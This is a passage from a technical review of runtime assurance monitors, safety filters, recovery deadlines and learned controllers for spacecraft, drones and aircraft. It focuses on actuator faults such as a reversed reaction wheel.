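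Several hybrids have compensated for imperfect base controllers. Johannink and colleagues deliberately added a constant offset to the controller's commands, and the learned term could learn to counteract it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the correction worked on a drone 50% heavier than the one used in training. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) added a bounded correction to a physics-based controller for a simulated leg-rehabilitation robot. On one path, the correction reduced the tracking error from 2.2 to 1.2 centimetres but used more of the joints' safe range, and the number of joint-limit samples rose from 44 to 101.

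Khoshnazar and colleagues also retrained Pham and colleagues' end-to-end approach on their own 28 tasks. It succeeded in only 19.6% of runs with a healthy arm and 10.1% with the new locked joint. This shows how much a working base policy can simplify training, but not that end-to-end policies cope badly with faults, because the retrained policy had not learned the tasks even with a healthy arm. An end-to-end policy also depends on a model if it trains in a simulator, as the pendulum policy trained without friction did.

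The objection is right about errors larger than the correction is allowed to be. Johannink and colleagues' learned term could overcome a poor base controller partly because it had no cap and had hours to train on the task. Lowering the cap protects better against the learned part's mistakes but leaves more of the base controller's mistakes uncorrected. If the base controller has the actuator's sign wrong, a correction capped below 100% of its command is too small to fix the error. The controller then has to correct the sign separately, as BAPR does, before adding a small learned term.

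## Can a safety monitor guard a controller that must test a faulty actuator?

A cap always limits a learned correction, even when the correction is right. A runtime monitor leaves the main controller in charge and takes over only when the machine appears to be in danger. After an actuator fault, though, a controller that is about to recover can look almost the same as one that is about to lose control of the machine.

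### How runtime assurance works

A system with runtime assurance has a main controller that is too complex to verify, such as a neural network, and a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. A monitor checks the machine while it runs, and a switching rule determines when the fallback takes over. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an alarm is not enough without a fallback and a condition for switching to it. AFMC, the US Air Force's materiel command, cites the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as an example, which takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground.

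*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* relaxes the requirement that the fallback controller be verified in advance. Checks during operation can replace that proof, so the fallback can be a model predictive controller or a neural network.

A safety filter intervenes more gently. It changes a command only if the command would break a safety condition, and then as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a method that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains in detail. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. In the simplest version, the filter allows only commands for which

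rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose the spacecraft with an inertia of 1 kg·m² must not turn faster than 0.1 radians per second. Then h is 0.1 − rate, and with α = 1 the condition becomes

command ≤ 0.1 − rate

At a turning rate of 0.04, the filter passes a command of 0.05 newton-metres unchanged and reduces a command of 0.3 to 0.06. If a disturbance pushes the rate to 0.12, the filter allows only commands of −0.02 or lower, which brake the craft. A limit on the angle needs a more complex condition, because a torque changes the turning rate immediately but the angle only later.

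Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, combined a filter and a switching monitor to enforce 14 safety limits on simulated satellites with neural controllers. They also found that, unless the reward penalised interventions, a network trained with such protection can come to rely on it in risky states instead of learning to act safely itself. A fault that disabled the protection would then leave the satellite controlled by a network that had not learned to act safely.

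### A recovery can look like a failure

A controller must move an actuator to find out what it does, so the controller's error may grow before it shrinks. Suppose the spacecraft with the gentle PD gains of 1 and 2 is at rest 2 degrees off target when a wheel's response to commands reverses. The controller needs one second of motion to identify the reversal, and then it flips the sign of its commands.

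By then the error is 4.4 degrees and the craft is turning outward at 7.4 degrees per second. The error peaks at 6.3 degrees, 0.6 seconds after the correction, and returns to 2 degrees about four seconds after the fault.

A monitor that switches to the fallback at 5 degrees would stop this recovery when it was about to succeed, because the error crosses that limit 0.09 seconds after the controller corrects the sign. A controller that never identified the fault would cross the limit at almost the same moment, so the angle alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Raising the limit to 7 degrees would allow this recovery but not one that started 4 degrees off target, where the error would peak at 12.6 degrees.

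The mistake does more harm if the monitor latches, meaning it never returns control to the main controller. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes algorithms that keep the backup in charge permanently once they find the main controller faulty, and mentions reactivating the main controller as an alternative. Latching prevents a bad controller from causing a second emergency and stops the two controllers from alternating endlessly. But a spacecraft in safe mode does no useful work, and JPL's *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* lists unnecessary safe modes that harm the mission among the problems with current fault protection.

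### A deadline for recovery

Shojaei encountered this conflict in AMPLE-GNC. The system's runtime shield enforces nine rules written in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time. A model checker, a program that searches for violations of such rules, confirmed that the shield's predictor is sound. But a shield that latched into a safe holding mode could still suppress a controller that could have recovered.

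Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a deadline for recovery. An earlier paper, *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), constructs shields that guarantee recovery within a fixed time after a single temporary fault, provided the designers modelled that fault. Shojaei instead calculates the deadline from recorded recoveries, using a statistical method called split conformal prediction.

In the standard form of this method, the designer trains the controller and then records how long it takes to recover from n other faults. "Split" refers to keeping these recordings separate from the training data. If the next fault comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its recovery time is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 times. For an allowed error rate ε, the designer sorts the recorded times from shortest to longest and picks the one at position

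k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 recorded times and a 5% allowed error, k is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so the deadline is the 95th shortest time. The next recovery has at least a 95% chance of meeting it. The calculation works for any distribution of recovery times, but it needs at least 19 recordings for a 5% error rate and 99 for 1%.

AMPLE-GNC combines the deadline with what Shojaei calls adaptation-aware engagement, which presumably keeps the shield from intervening too early while the controller is still adapting. With both, the controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught runs that did not recover. (Shojaei's phrase is "94.5% autonomous", which could also refer to a share of runs.)

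This percentage is hard to interpret on its own, since a monitor that never intervened would score 100%. A fuller evaluation would also report how many failing runs the shield stopped, how late it stopped them and how many good recoveries it interrupted. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) similarly argues that a conformal method's guaranteed rate does not show how often a deployed system acts or defers, or how many errors it makes when it acts.

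### What the 5% covers

The 5% in the example limits how often the monitor interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded, not how often it misses a failure. Any run that has not recovered by the deadline triggers the fallback, as long as the sensors can detect whether the machine has recovered. With a later deadline, the monitor interrupts fewer good recoveries but leaves a failing controller running for longer.

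The designer also has to decide how to count recorded runs in which the controller never recovered. If their recovery times count as infinite, the 95th shortest of 99 times is finite only if at most four runs failed. AMPLE-GNC's controller failed on 5.6% of continuous-gain faults inside its training envelope, which is about five or six runs in 99, so a 5% error rate might give no deadline. If the designer leaves the failed runs out, the guarantee applies only to faults from which the controller recovers.

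The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of fault. Suppose 95 of the 99 recordings are of weak wheels, which recover within four seconds, and the other four are of reversed wheels, which take longer. The deadline would then be the slowest weak-wheel recovery. The monitor would interrupt nearly every recovery from a reversal, yet the overall error rate would be about 5%. A separate deadline for reversals would solve this, but it would require at least 19 recorded reversals and a way to tell during operation that the wheel has reversed.

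Chance also affects which recoveries were recorded. With 99 recordings, the 90% confidence interval for the true rate of interrupted recoveries is about 2% to 9%.

All of these figures depend on new faults resembling the recorded ones. Outside its training envelope, AMPLE-GNC's controller recovered much less often, and its successful recoveries may also have taken longer. If so, a deadline calculated inside the envelope could interrupt far more than 5% of those recoveries. Rushby describes a similar difficulty for damaged aircraft in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. Any certificate for an adaptive controller requires assumptions about the damage, and Rushby considers it almost impossible to state useful ones, because any part of a flight surface might come off cleanly or stay attached and flap.

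### Damage before the deadline

A recovery deadline limits how long a controller has to recover, but not how much harm it can do in that time. If a reversed wheel applies 0.5 newton-metres of torque for ten seconds to a spacecraft at rest, the craft will be turning at 5 radians per second, or about 48 revolutions a minute. A monitor with a ten-second deadline would catch this failure, but perhaps too late to save the solar panels.

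Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) developed a conformal method that accounts for how severe violations are, whereas standard adaptive methods only count them (*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*). The method is also meant for conditions that change over time, which would help with unfamiliar faults.

A designer can also add a second switching rule based on whether the fallback could still save the machine. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses a monitor that lets the main controller cross a safety limit but switches to the recovery mode while that mode can still bring the machine back.

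For the unstable machine from earlier, with next x = 1.2x + g·u and commands limited to 1 in either direction, a fallback that knows the sign of g can recover from any error below 5. Even if the main controller pushes the wrong way at full strength, an error below 3.3 stays below 5 after one step. Under such a rule, the monitor can therefore let the controller test the actuator freely while the error is below 3.3.

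How long the fallback takes also matters. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) notes that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not set a real-time deadline for correcting a potentially unsafe trajectory.

The method in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* needs an accurate model of the recovery mode but not of the main controller's behaviour, which is a major advantage when the main controller is a neural network. But an actuator fault can make the model of the recovery mode wrong too. If the fallback in the example uses the reversed actuator as if it were healthy, the range of errors it can recover from shrinks from 5 to zero.

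### When the fault also affects the monitor

A safety filter has the same weakness if it predicts motion with the wrong actuator gain. But the filter that limits the turning rate to 0.1 radians per second still works when the wheel is at half strength, at least without disturbances, because the wheel still pushes in the expected direction.

The filter becomes harmful when the wheel is reversed. Suppose the rate has reached 0.12. The filter requires a command of −0.02 or lower to brake the craft, but the reversed wheel speeds it up. The excess over the limit then at least doubles every 0.7 seconds. A main controller that has identified the reversal might send +0.2, which would brake the craft, but the filter predicts that this would speed it up and replaces the command with −0.02.

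Milder faults may also be a problem while a filter is intervening. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) tested a barrier-function filter that kept the simulated aircraft it was designed for within its pitch-rate limits. Whenever the filter was active, however, the control loop lost its entire gain margin, which is the amount by which an actuator's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable.

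Researchers have designed filters that tolerate actuator errors, though usually within limits that a reversal would exceed:

- *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) covers unknown changes to the command that stay within known proportions. If the gain lies between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a filter can be sure that a braking command will brake. If it lies between −1 and 1, no command is certain to slow the craft.
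- *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats the fault as an error added to the command. Small errors leave the safe range intact, and with a suitable design, larger ones widen it gradually. A reversal adds an error twice the size of the command, so stronger braking would also make the error larger.
- *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022) combines a fault detector with a safety controller that takes over only when necessary. Its guarantee requires the uncertainty in the model to stay within a known bound.

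*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to keep a machine safe when an attacker may have taken over some of its actuators. The method relies on the remaining, trusted actuators and works whatever signal the attacker sends, so it can also cover a reversed actuator. The trusted actuators must be strong enough to overpower the suspect ones. For example, if a suspect wheel can produce up to 0.2 newton-metres and trusted thrusters can produce 0.5, the thrusters can always brake with a net torque of at least 0.3 newton-metres.

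Switching off the suspect wheel and using only the thrusters would be simpler, provided the monitor can identify that wheel. But the other actuators can also be unreliable, as Hitomi's wrongly configured thrusters were.

How much the shield helps AMPLE-GNC therefore depends on which actuators its safe holding mode uses. If that mode applies a PD formula to the same reversed wheel, the error will keep growing after the shield switches to it.

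### Planning tests that are safe

The methods described so far let the controller choose its commands and then decide whether to intervene. Ragan (2025), in *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, a doctoral thesis at Caltech, builds the safety limit into the choice of test commands. The method is s-FEAST, short for Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree search, and it uses physical models and search rather than a trained network:

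1. It starts with a list of possible faults and a probability for each. For every fault on the list, a separate filter estimates where the spacecraft would be and how fast it would be moving if that fault were the true one.
2. It simulates many sequences of thruster commands and possible measurements, which branch like a tree. It explores the more promising branches further.
3. It scores each simulated step by how much the measurements reveal about the fault. A step scores zero if it does not pass a check that the spacecraft has at least a 90% chance of being safe.
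4. It carries out the first command of the best plan, updates the probabilities and plans again.

A fully safe plan always scores higher than a plan of the same length with an unsafe step, however much information the unsafe plan would provide. In a plan of K steps, each safe step scores between K/(K + 1) and 1. With four steps, a fully safe plan scores at least 3.2, while a plan with one unsafe step scores at most 3.

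To check a step, s-FEAST draws sample positions and calculates each one's margin of safety, such as its distance from an obstacle. With many samples, the step passes if the average margin is at least 3.2 times the standard deviation. This rule guarantees a 90% chance of safety for any distribution of positions, so it is often stricter than necessary. If the margins followed a normal distribution, a step that just passed would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being unsafe.

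Ragan tested s-FEAST on a robot that floats on a cushion of air above a very flat floor, which imitates the nearly frictionless motion of a spacecraft. The robot was heading for a model comet, and both thrusters that would normally slow it had failed. It had to turn round before it could brake with other thrusters. With 0.78 seconds of computing time per step, enough for about 85 simulated futures, s-FEAST identified the fault and avoided the comet. An earlier version that sought information without considering safety hit it.

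In simulation, Ragan compared s-FEAST with four alternatives, running 1,000 trials of each. The barrier-function filter and the trajectory planner both assumed that the most probable fault was the true one. The greedy method looked only one step ahead for the most informative safe command. The table gives the share of trials that stayed safe when the spacecraft started 10 metres from an obstacle, moving towards it at 1 metre per second.

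| Method | Both braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters at 20% strength, forward thrusters stuck 10% on |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures per step | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures per step | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Barrier-function filter | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Trajectory planner | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Greedy testing | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random commands | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The barrier-function filter would have kept the spacecraft safe with a correct model, but it failed because it relied on a wrong assumption about the fault and never tested it. The filter and the trajectory planner detected the dead thrusters only when braking. In one example, s-FEAST first moved the spacecraft sideways, past the obstacle, which gave it time to identify the failed thrusters and turn round.

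Other trials started at rest and involved up to three randomly chosen dead components. Safety alone did not require the filter or the trajectory planner to move, so they diagnosed only about 20% of these faults. Greedy testing and random commands, which do not account for safety, diagnosed about as many faults as s-FEAST but stayed safe in only about 17% of trials.

s-FEAST's own results on the collision course fell short of 90%. This doesn't contradict its safety rule, which applies to each step and averages over all the faults that still seem possible. At the start of each trial, s-FEAST considered 40 faults equally likely, but the true one was always among the most dangerous. As with the recovery deadline, a good average can hide poor results on the faults that matter most. The search also had limited computing time, and increasing the number of simulated futures from 80 to 200 raised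 safety by 15 percentage points in both tests.

Caltech describes s-FEAST as an emergency response that takes over the spacecraft's computing power when something seems wrong and hands control back once it has dealt with the danger. It could also test the actuators before a risky manoeuvre, while the spacecraft can still tolerate a larger error.

Ragan's fault list includes dead, weak, biased and stuck thrusters, but no reversed or swapped ones. The planning method could include them, since each fault only needs a model of how the spacecraft would respond. But s-FEAST assumes that the true fault is on its list and stays constant during the diagnosis. If a thruster were reversed and the list didn't include that fault, every simulated future would use the wrong sign for that thruster, and the 90% safety check would be as unreliable as the barrier-function filter's check.

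## Where should learned parts sit in a safety-critical system?

Engineers have flown learned controllers on small satellites, a robot inside the International Space Station, a fighter jet and racing drones. The networks' commands ranged from a pointing direction down to the speed of a single motor. The level of the command determines which faults the network can respond to and how much of the machine still relies on a conventional control law, which may assume the wrong sign for the actuator.

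### What the networks commanded in flight

The table runs from the highest level of command to the lowest.

| System | The network's output | Conventional control beneath it | What could override the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6U CubeSat, a satellite the size of a large shoebox | A target attitude | The satellite's attitude controller | Safety guardrails |
| X-62A, a modified F-16 | Throttle, roll rate and load factor | The aircraft's flight control system | Automatic limits and a safety pilot |
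| Swift, a racing drone | Total thrust and turning rates | A control law that sets the four motors | Usually a remote motor cut-off |
| Astrobee, a space-station robot | A force and a torque | Software that divides them among the fan thrusters | A switch back to the standard controller |
| InnoCube, a smaller satellite | A torque for each reaction wheel | Only the wheels' own electronics | A "Safety Cage" that stops all commands |
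| Racing drones from Delft | A command for each motor | Only the motors' own electronics | Usually a remote motor cut-off |

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested a neural network that had to keep a sensor on a 6U CubeSat aimed at a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with real attitude-control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the target attitudes were calculated, and showed that the network had to issue targets less often so that the satellite could settle in between. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests had predicted. Hobbs and colleagues note that the hardware tests could include faulty actuators, but they have not yet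 done this.

AI software first flew the X-62A in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights leading up to dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a simulation study, divides the work between a network trained by reinforcement learning, which commands throttle, roll rate and load factor (lift divided by weight), and the aircraft's own control system, which tracks those commands.

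The flights had both automatic and manual overrides. The Air Current reports that an automatic system from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilots could also disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Dogfighting was the main test, so the flights provide little evidence about control with damaged surfaces.

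The same jet has since carried a gentler kind of override. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the pilot's command with a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The software continually predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. While the predicted path stays well inside the limits, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the jet within limits on altitude, g-force and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human flew all the tests, although the method is also meant for AI controllers. The software's predictions come from a model of the aircraft, so a reversed aileron would make both the prediction and the backup manoeuvre wrong.

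### A robot and a satellite under direct learned control

Astrobee is a cube about 30 centimetres across that uses electric fans to move through the space station. On 27 May 2025, a US Naval Research Laboratory team replaced its standard controller with a trained network for about seven minutes. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres, including two attempts to dock. The network received only the current errors and velocities.

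The first docking attempt failed, possibly because the robot had lost track of its position. When the position error exceeded a preset threshold, the software switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. The second attempt succeeded. Across simulation, ground tests and flight, the network was less accurate than the standard controller but stayed within the success criteria. Chapin and colleagues leave recovery from a thruster failure to future work.

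Switching to the standard controller worked because the problem occurred upstream of the allocation software and thrusters, which both controllers share. It would not have helped if a fan thruster had pushed the wrong way, because the standard controller's force commands would have gone through the same software to the same thruster.

On InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025, a network sets the torque of each of the three reaction wheels once a second, without even an allocation step (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*). The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and fits in a 105-kilobyte file. It was trained entirely in simulation, where the satellite's inertia varied by up to 15% but the wheels had no faults.

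In two series totalling 13 manoeuvres, the network always brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis. The satellite's PD controller did so in 5 of the 13 and came within 2 degrees in all of them. But nobody had tuned the PD controller for precision, since the mission needed accuracy only to within 17 degrees, and Djebko and colleagues don't present the result as a test of which controller is better. For a repeated large turn, the network took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation.

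Nobody injected a fault, but the wheels malfunctioned in ways that training had not included. After switching on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Near zero speed, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds and then jumped. The satellite still reached its target, taking 58 seconds in one run with unresponsive wheels at the start and 132 seconds in the run with the jumps.

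These were temporary losses, with a gain of 0 followed by a return to 1. A controller can survive them without recognising them, because it only has to keep commanding torque until the wheel responds. It would have to recognise a reversal, however. The network's 39 inputs include the last torque command and the wheel speeds before and after it, so they would show that a wheel was running backward, but training on healthy wheels did not require the network to use that evidence.

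On InnoCube, a separate module limits the wheels' torque and speed, and shuts the controller down if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. The satellite then drifts without commands, which is safe because its solar panels collect enough power while it tumbles. The module never had to intervene.

### Thrust and turning rates, or motors directly?

Drone racing teams have tried two boundaries between the network and the control law, and they can compare the results by race time. A quadrotor usually has a fast inner loop that measures its turning rates and adjusts the four motors until those rates match the command. A network can send commands to this loop or replace it.

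Early results favoured keeping the low-level control loop that turns thrust and turning-rate commands into rotor commands. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza found that networks commanding thrust and turning rates transferred from simulation to real drones more robustly than networks commanding each rotor's thrust. Swift, described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), also commanded thrust and turning rates, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

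Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2024) argued in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* that the inner loop slows the quadcopter, because the network has to leave a margin for it. They compared a network that commanded the motors directly with one that commanded thrust and turning rates. The direct network was 1.39 seconds faster in simulation but only 0.17 seconds faster in real flight, about an eighth of the simulated advantage. It also needed a learned correction to the simulator and a way to adapt to errors in the modelled thrust.

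In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), Ferede, Blaha and colleagues measured the tradeoff between robustness and speed. Motor-level networks trained without domain randomization failed on the real drones. Wider randomization made them more reliable but slower. One network could fly two quite different drones, though slightly slower than networks trained for each. In April 2025, a Delft drone whose network commanded the motors directly beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi.

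All of these races were between drones without faults. A motor fault would reveal a difference between the two designs that lap times do not. If one motor pushes the wrong way, the inner loop sends it the wrong correction, and a network above the loop cannot command that motor individually. A motor-level network could reverse that motor's command, provided it had a record of recent commands and had trained on reversals. The network that flew both drones received only the current state, so it could not have identified the faulty motor.

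### Keeping the network above the control law

One school would confine learning to proposals and estimates that a separate layer can check before they affect an actuator. A target attitude is easy to check because simple geometry determines whether it points the sensor at the Sun. Engineers can also analyse the control law underneath it. Chapin and colleagues call such analysis vitally important for spacecraft, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*, Kenneth Stewart, one of the Astrobee researchers, says there are "no good ways to mathematically prove that RL algorithms work correctly". According to Hobbs and colleagues, formal proofs for neural networks still work only for small state spaces and short time horizons.

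Spacecraft researchers have used this arrangement for some time. For example, Lu and colleagues cite a guidance policy that outputs velocities for a conventional controller to track.

The drawback is that a high-level check has fewer ways to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues explain that guardrails with access only to target attitudes can modify the target or switch to a backup, but can't directly enforce a limit on torque or turning rate, so they tend to intervene too early. Guardrails with access to the torque commands can enforce several limits at once with small changes. In practice, different companies may build different layers, and a guardrail may have no access to the lower ones. These limitations are a reason to give the guardrail low-level access, which doesn't require giving the network that access too.

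A bigger weakness is that checking a proposed attitude does not detect faults in the wheel that has to carry it out. If that wheel is faulty, the lower-level control law can drive the satellite away from the proposed attitude, even when that attitude is safe.

Learned estimates are more useful here than learned attitude proposals. If the learned part outputs the sign of a wheel's gain, as in BAPR, another program can test that estimate directly by commanding a short torque and measuring which way the satellite turns. A proposed attitude offers no comparable test of the actuator. Both designs keep learning "above" the controller, but only the estimating design helps when a wheel's gain reverses sign.

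### Putting the network in the inner loop

The opposite argument is that hand-designed loops can be faulty. For example, a steering controller that assumes sideways acceleration is proportional to steering torque may perform badly in a car where it isn't. Hitomi's thruster settings and Vega's crossed cables were human errors in the lowest layers of control. A network placed above such a layer is affected by its mistakes and cannot bypass it to correct them.

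The direct evidence for better performance is modest. The Delft drones gained 0.17 seconds. InnoCube's network pointed more precisely than a loosely tuned PD controller, but Astrobee's network was less precise than the controller it replaced. Djebko and colleagues note that their network moves the wheels more aggressively than PD. They describe learned control as an addition to established methods, not a replacement for them.

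An inner-loop network depends on the assumptions built into its simulator. InnoCube's network depended on healthy wheels as much as a formula would have. Unless training includes reversals, a network has a fixed actuator sign built in, just as a formula does, and the assumption is harder to find in the network.

However, low-level access is an advantage when the network can infer the fault, because the network can change the command to one actuator directly instead of indirectly through a control law.

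### Broad learning behind independent barriers

A designer can also worry less about where the network sits and ask what would stop each dangerous outcome if the network behaved as badly as possible. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose a measure that fits this approach. The designer lists the critical hazards, meaning those that the risk assessment judged intolerable, and calculates

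coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier ÷ all critical hazards

A barrier counts toward coverage if it can act without relying on the learned policy. Examples are a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit, a separately enforced speed limit or a separately evaluated safety filter. Yang and colleagues set no minimum coverage, and they warn that coverage measures neither the remaining risk nor fitness for certification. The stricter position, that broad learning is acceptable only if every critical hazard has a barrier, requires a coverage of 1.

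The example is a satellite that carries a telescope and has four critical hazards. The last column of the table is an addition and not part of the measure.

| Critical hazard | Barrier | Independent of the policy? | Works with a reversed wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite spins too fast | A rate limit that shuts off the wheels | Yes | Yes |
| The telescope points at the Sun | A filter that uses the wheels to turn away | Yes | No |
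| The batteries run flat | A safe mode that uses thrusters to face the Sun | Yes | Yes |
| The thrusters use up their fuel | A penalty for fuel use during training | No | Not applicable |

Three of the four hazards have a qualifying barrier, so coverage is 0.75. A hard limit on total thruster firing would raise it to 1. But a reversed wheel would make the Sun filter turn the telescope the wrong way, and only three of the four barriers would still work. A shutter that closes over the telescope would solve this, because it depends on neither the policy nor the wheel.

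A safety mechanism can be independent of the learned policy and still depend on the faulty actuator. The Hitomi satellite is an extreme example. It had no learned policy, so its safe mode would have counted as policy-independent, but the thrusters used in that mode made the satellite spin faster. Yang and colleagues say that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensors, its timing and the channel that carries it. For actuator faults, a designer could go further and recalculate coverage for each listed fault.

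The measure is useful when software changes. If a hazard has an independent barrier, most of the safety argument for that hazard still holds when the policy is updated, and engineers need to recheck it mainly when the barrier, its sensors or the operating conditions change. Without such a barrier, every new version of the policy may require new evidence. However, the measure omits hazards that nobody listed, and it gives each listed hazard the same weight.

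Barriers also affect how to read a test record, because when an override ends a run, nobody learns what the network would have done next. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting a range whose lower end counts only the known bad outcomes and whose upper end adds every run cut short by an intervention. Astrobee's eight manoeuvres included no collisions and one intervention, so the share that would have ended in a collision lies between 0 and 12.5%. This range describes only those eight manoeuvres. If they were independent trials of equal difficulty, and the interrupted one would have ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 47% at 95% confidence.

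Averages can hide the same kind of problem in a larger record. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a warehouse robot succeeds in 96% of all runs but only 78% of those with low light and a partly hidden shelf. Those runs make up just 5% of the total, so they barely lower the average. Yang and colleagues would block the robot's release until it passes the threshold in that condition alone. A satellite that recovers from nearly every weak wheel but almost no reversed ones would fail the same test if its designers had listed reversals as a critical condition.

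### What aviation and road rules ask

Regulators have concentrated on models that stop learning before approval. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that are trained in advance and then frozen, in systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and monitor whether the system stays within those conditions. In November 2025, it began consulting on more detailed specifications as part of formal rulemaking. Both documents cover supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA has left reinforcement learning, the method used to train nearly all the controllers flown in the studies above, for later.

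SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working on a joint process standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In 2025 it was still a draft, and its planned first issue covered only models trained offline. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It calls for different ways to assure the two but sets no requirements.

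ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for road vehicles, is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It adds AI-specific safety work to two existing standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as built but perform too poorly. It also covers monitoring and reassessing changed models after the vehicle's release. All three documents were open to revision, so developers need to check which edition is in force.

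In spaceflight, the European standards body ECSS published a machine learning handbook in 2024. Djebko and colleagues took the Safety Cage design from it.

The focus on frozen models affects two kinds of adaptation very differently. An RMA controller updates its estimate of the fault in flight, but its weights never change, so it would seem to count as a frozen model. The F-15's network and the business-jet controller that kept training in flight would not, because their weights changed. Yang and colleagues treat any change to a safety-relevant component as creating a new unit that needs its own assessment, so a policy that updates its weights every second would need a new assessment every second. Hobbs and colleagues expect training to stay on the ground in the near term, and their framework does not cover verifying learning in orbit.

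Actuator failures fall mainly under older rules rather than these AI documents, and those rules apply whether or not the controller is learned. Rule 25.671 for large aeroplanes, for example, requires manufacturers to show that the aircraft can continue to fly and land safely after certain failures and jams in its flight controls. It also requires them to design or mark the parts so that incorrect assembly, the error that reversed the Embraer's ailerons, is unlikely. The manufacturer's safety case has to cover any learned controller, and a reversed actuator may also put the network outside the operating conditions it was approved for.

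### One reversed wheel, several designs

InnoCube's published figures are detailed enough to work through a wheel reversal. Suppose the satellite is at rest, 10 degrees from its target about its long axis, when the wheel on that axis starts to respond backwards. The wheel otherwise responds normally, and the experiments' torque limit applies.

With the satellite's own PD controller, the error grows slowly at first, then faster, reaching about 11 degrees after two seconds, 14 after four and 23 after six. The wheel reaches its torque limit about a second later. After about 10 seconds the satellite is nearly 80 degrees off target and turning at 20 degrees per second, the speed at which the Safety Cage shuts the controller down.

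A network that outputs target attitudes would hardly change this. It would have to output a target 20 degrees away from the real one, in the direction the satellite had already drifted, to get the right torque from the reversed wheel, and then keep moving that target as the satellite moved. If the network was trained above a healthy controller, nothing in its training would teach it to do this. A check on the network's targets would not raise an alarm either, because the targets would still be safe while the satellite swept across the sky.

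A learned sign estimate is much more promising. In the first second, the PD command changes the turning rate by 0.4 degrees per second in the wrong direction, more than 20 times the noise in the gyroscope readings. If the software flips the sign after two seconds, the error peaks at about 11.5 degrees and the satellite returns to its target. The estimator should rely on the gyroscope more than on the wheel-speed sensor, which on InnoCube once jumped by 185 revolutions per minute while the satellite's attitude did not change. The estimator also has to wait if the wheel does not respond, because a dead wheel gives no evidence of its sign.

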